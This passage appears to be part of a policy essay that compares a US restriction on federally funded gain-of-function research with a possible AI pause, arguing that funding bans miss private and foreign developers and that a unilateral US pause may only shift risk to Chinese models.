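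The United States' 2026 policy forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which weakens the claim that governments can't even restrict that research. But the policy came 15 years after the first bird flu results, and it doesn't cover private companies or foreign laboratories that work without American grants. It shows that a government can stop funding something dangerous, which is much easier than stopping a profitable industry.

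An equivalent measure for AI would achieve almost nothing, because the leading companies don't need grants. Even a law that stopped all of them would still not apply to developers abroad. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Chinese companies already build models near the frontier, so if only the United States paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. A virus ban in one country still prevents the accidents that its own laboratories would have caused, whereas an AI pause in one country may only delay the most dangerous system until a rival builds it.
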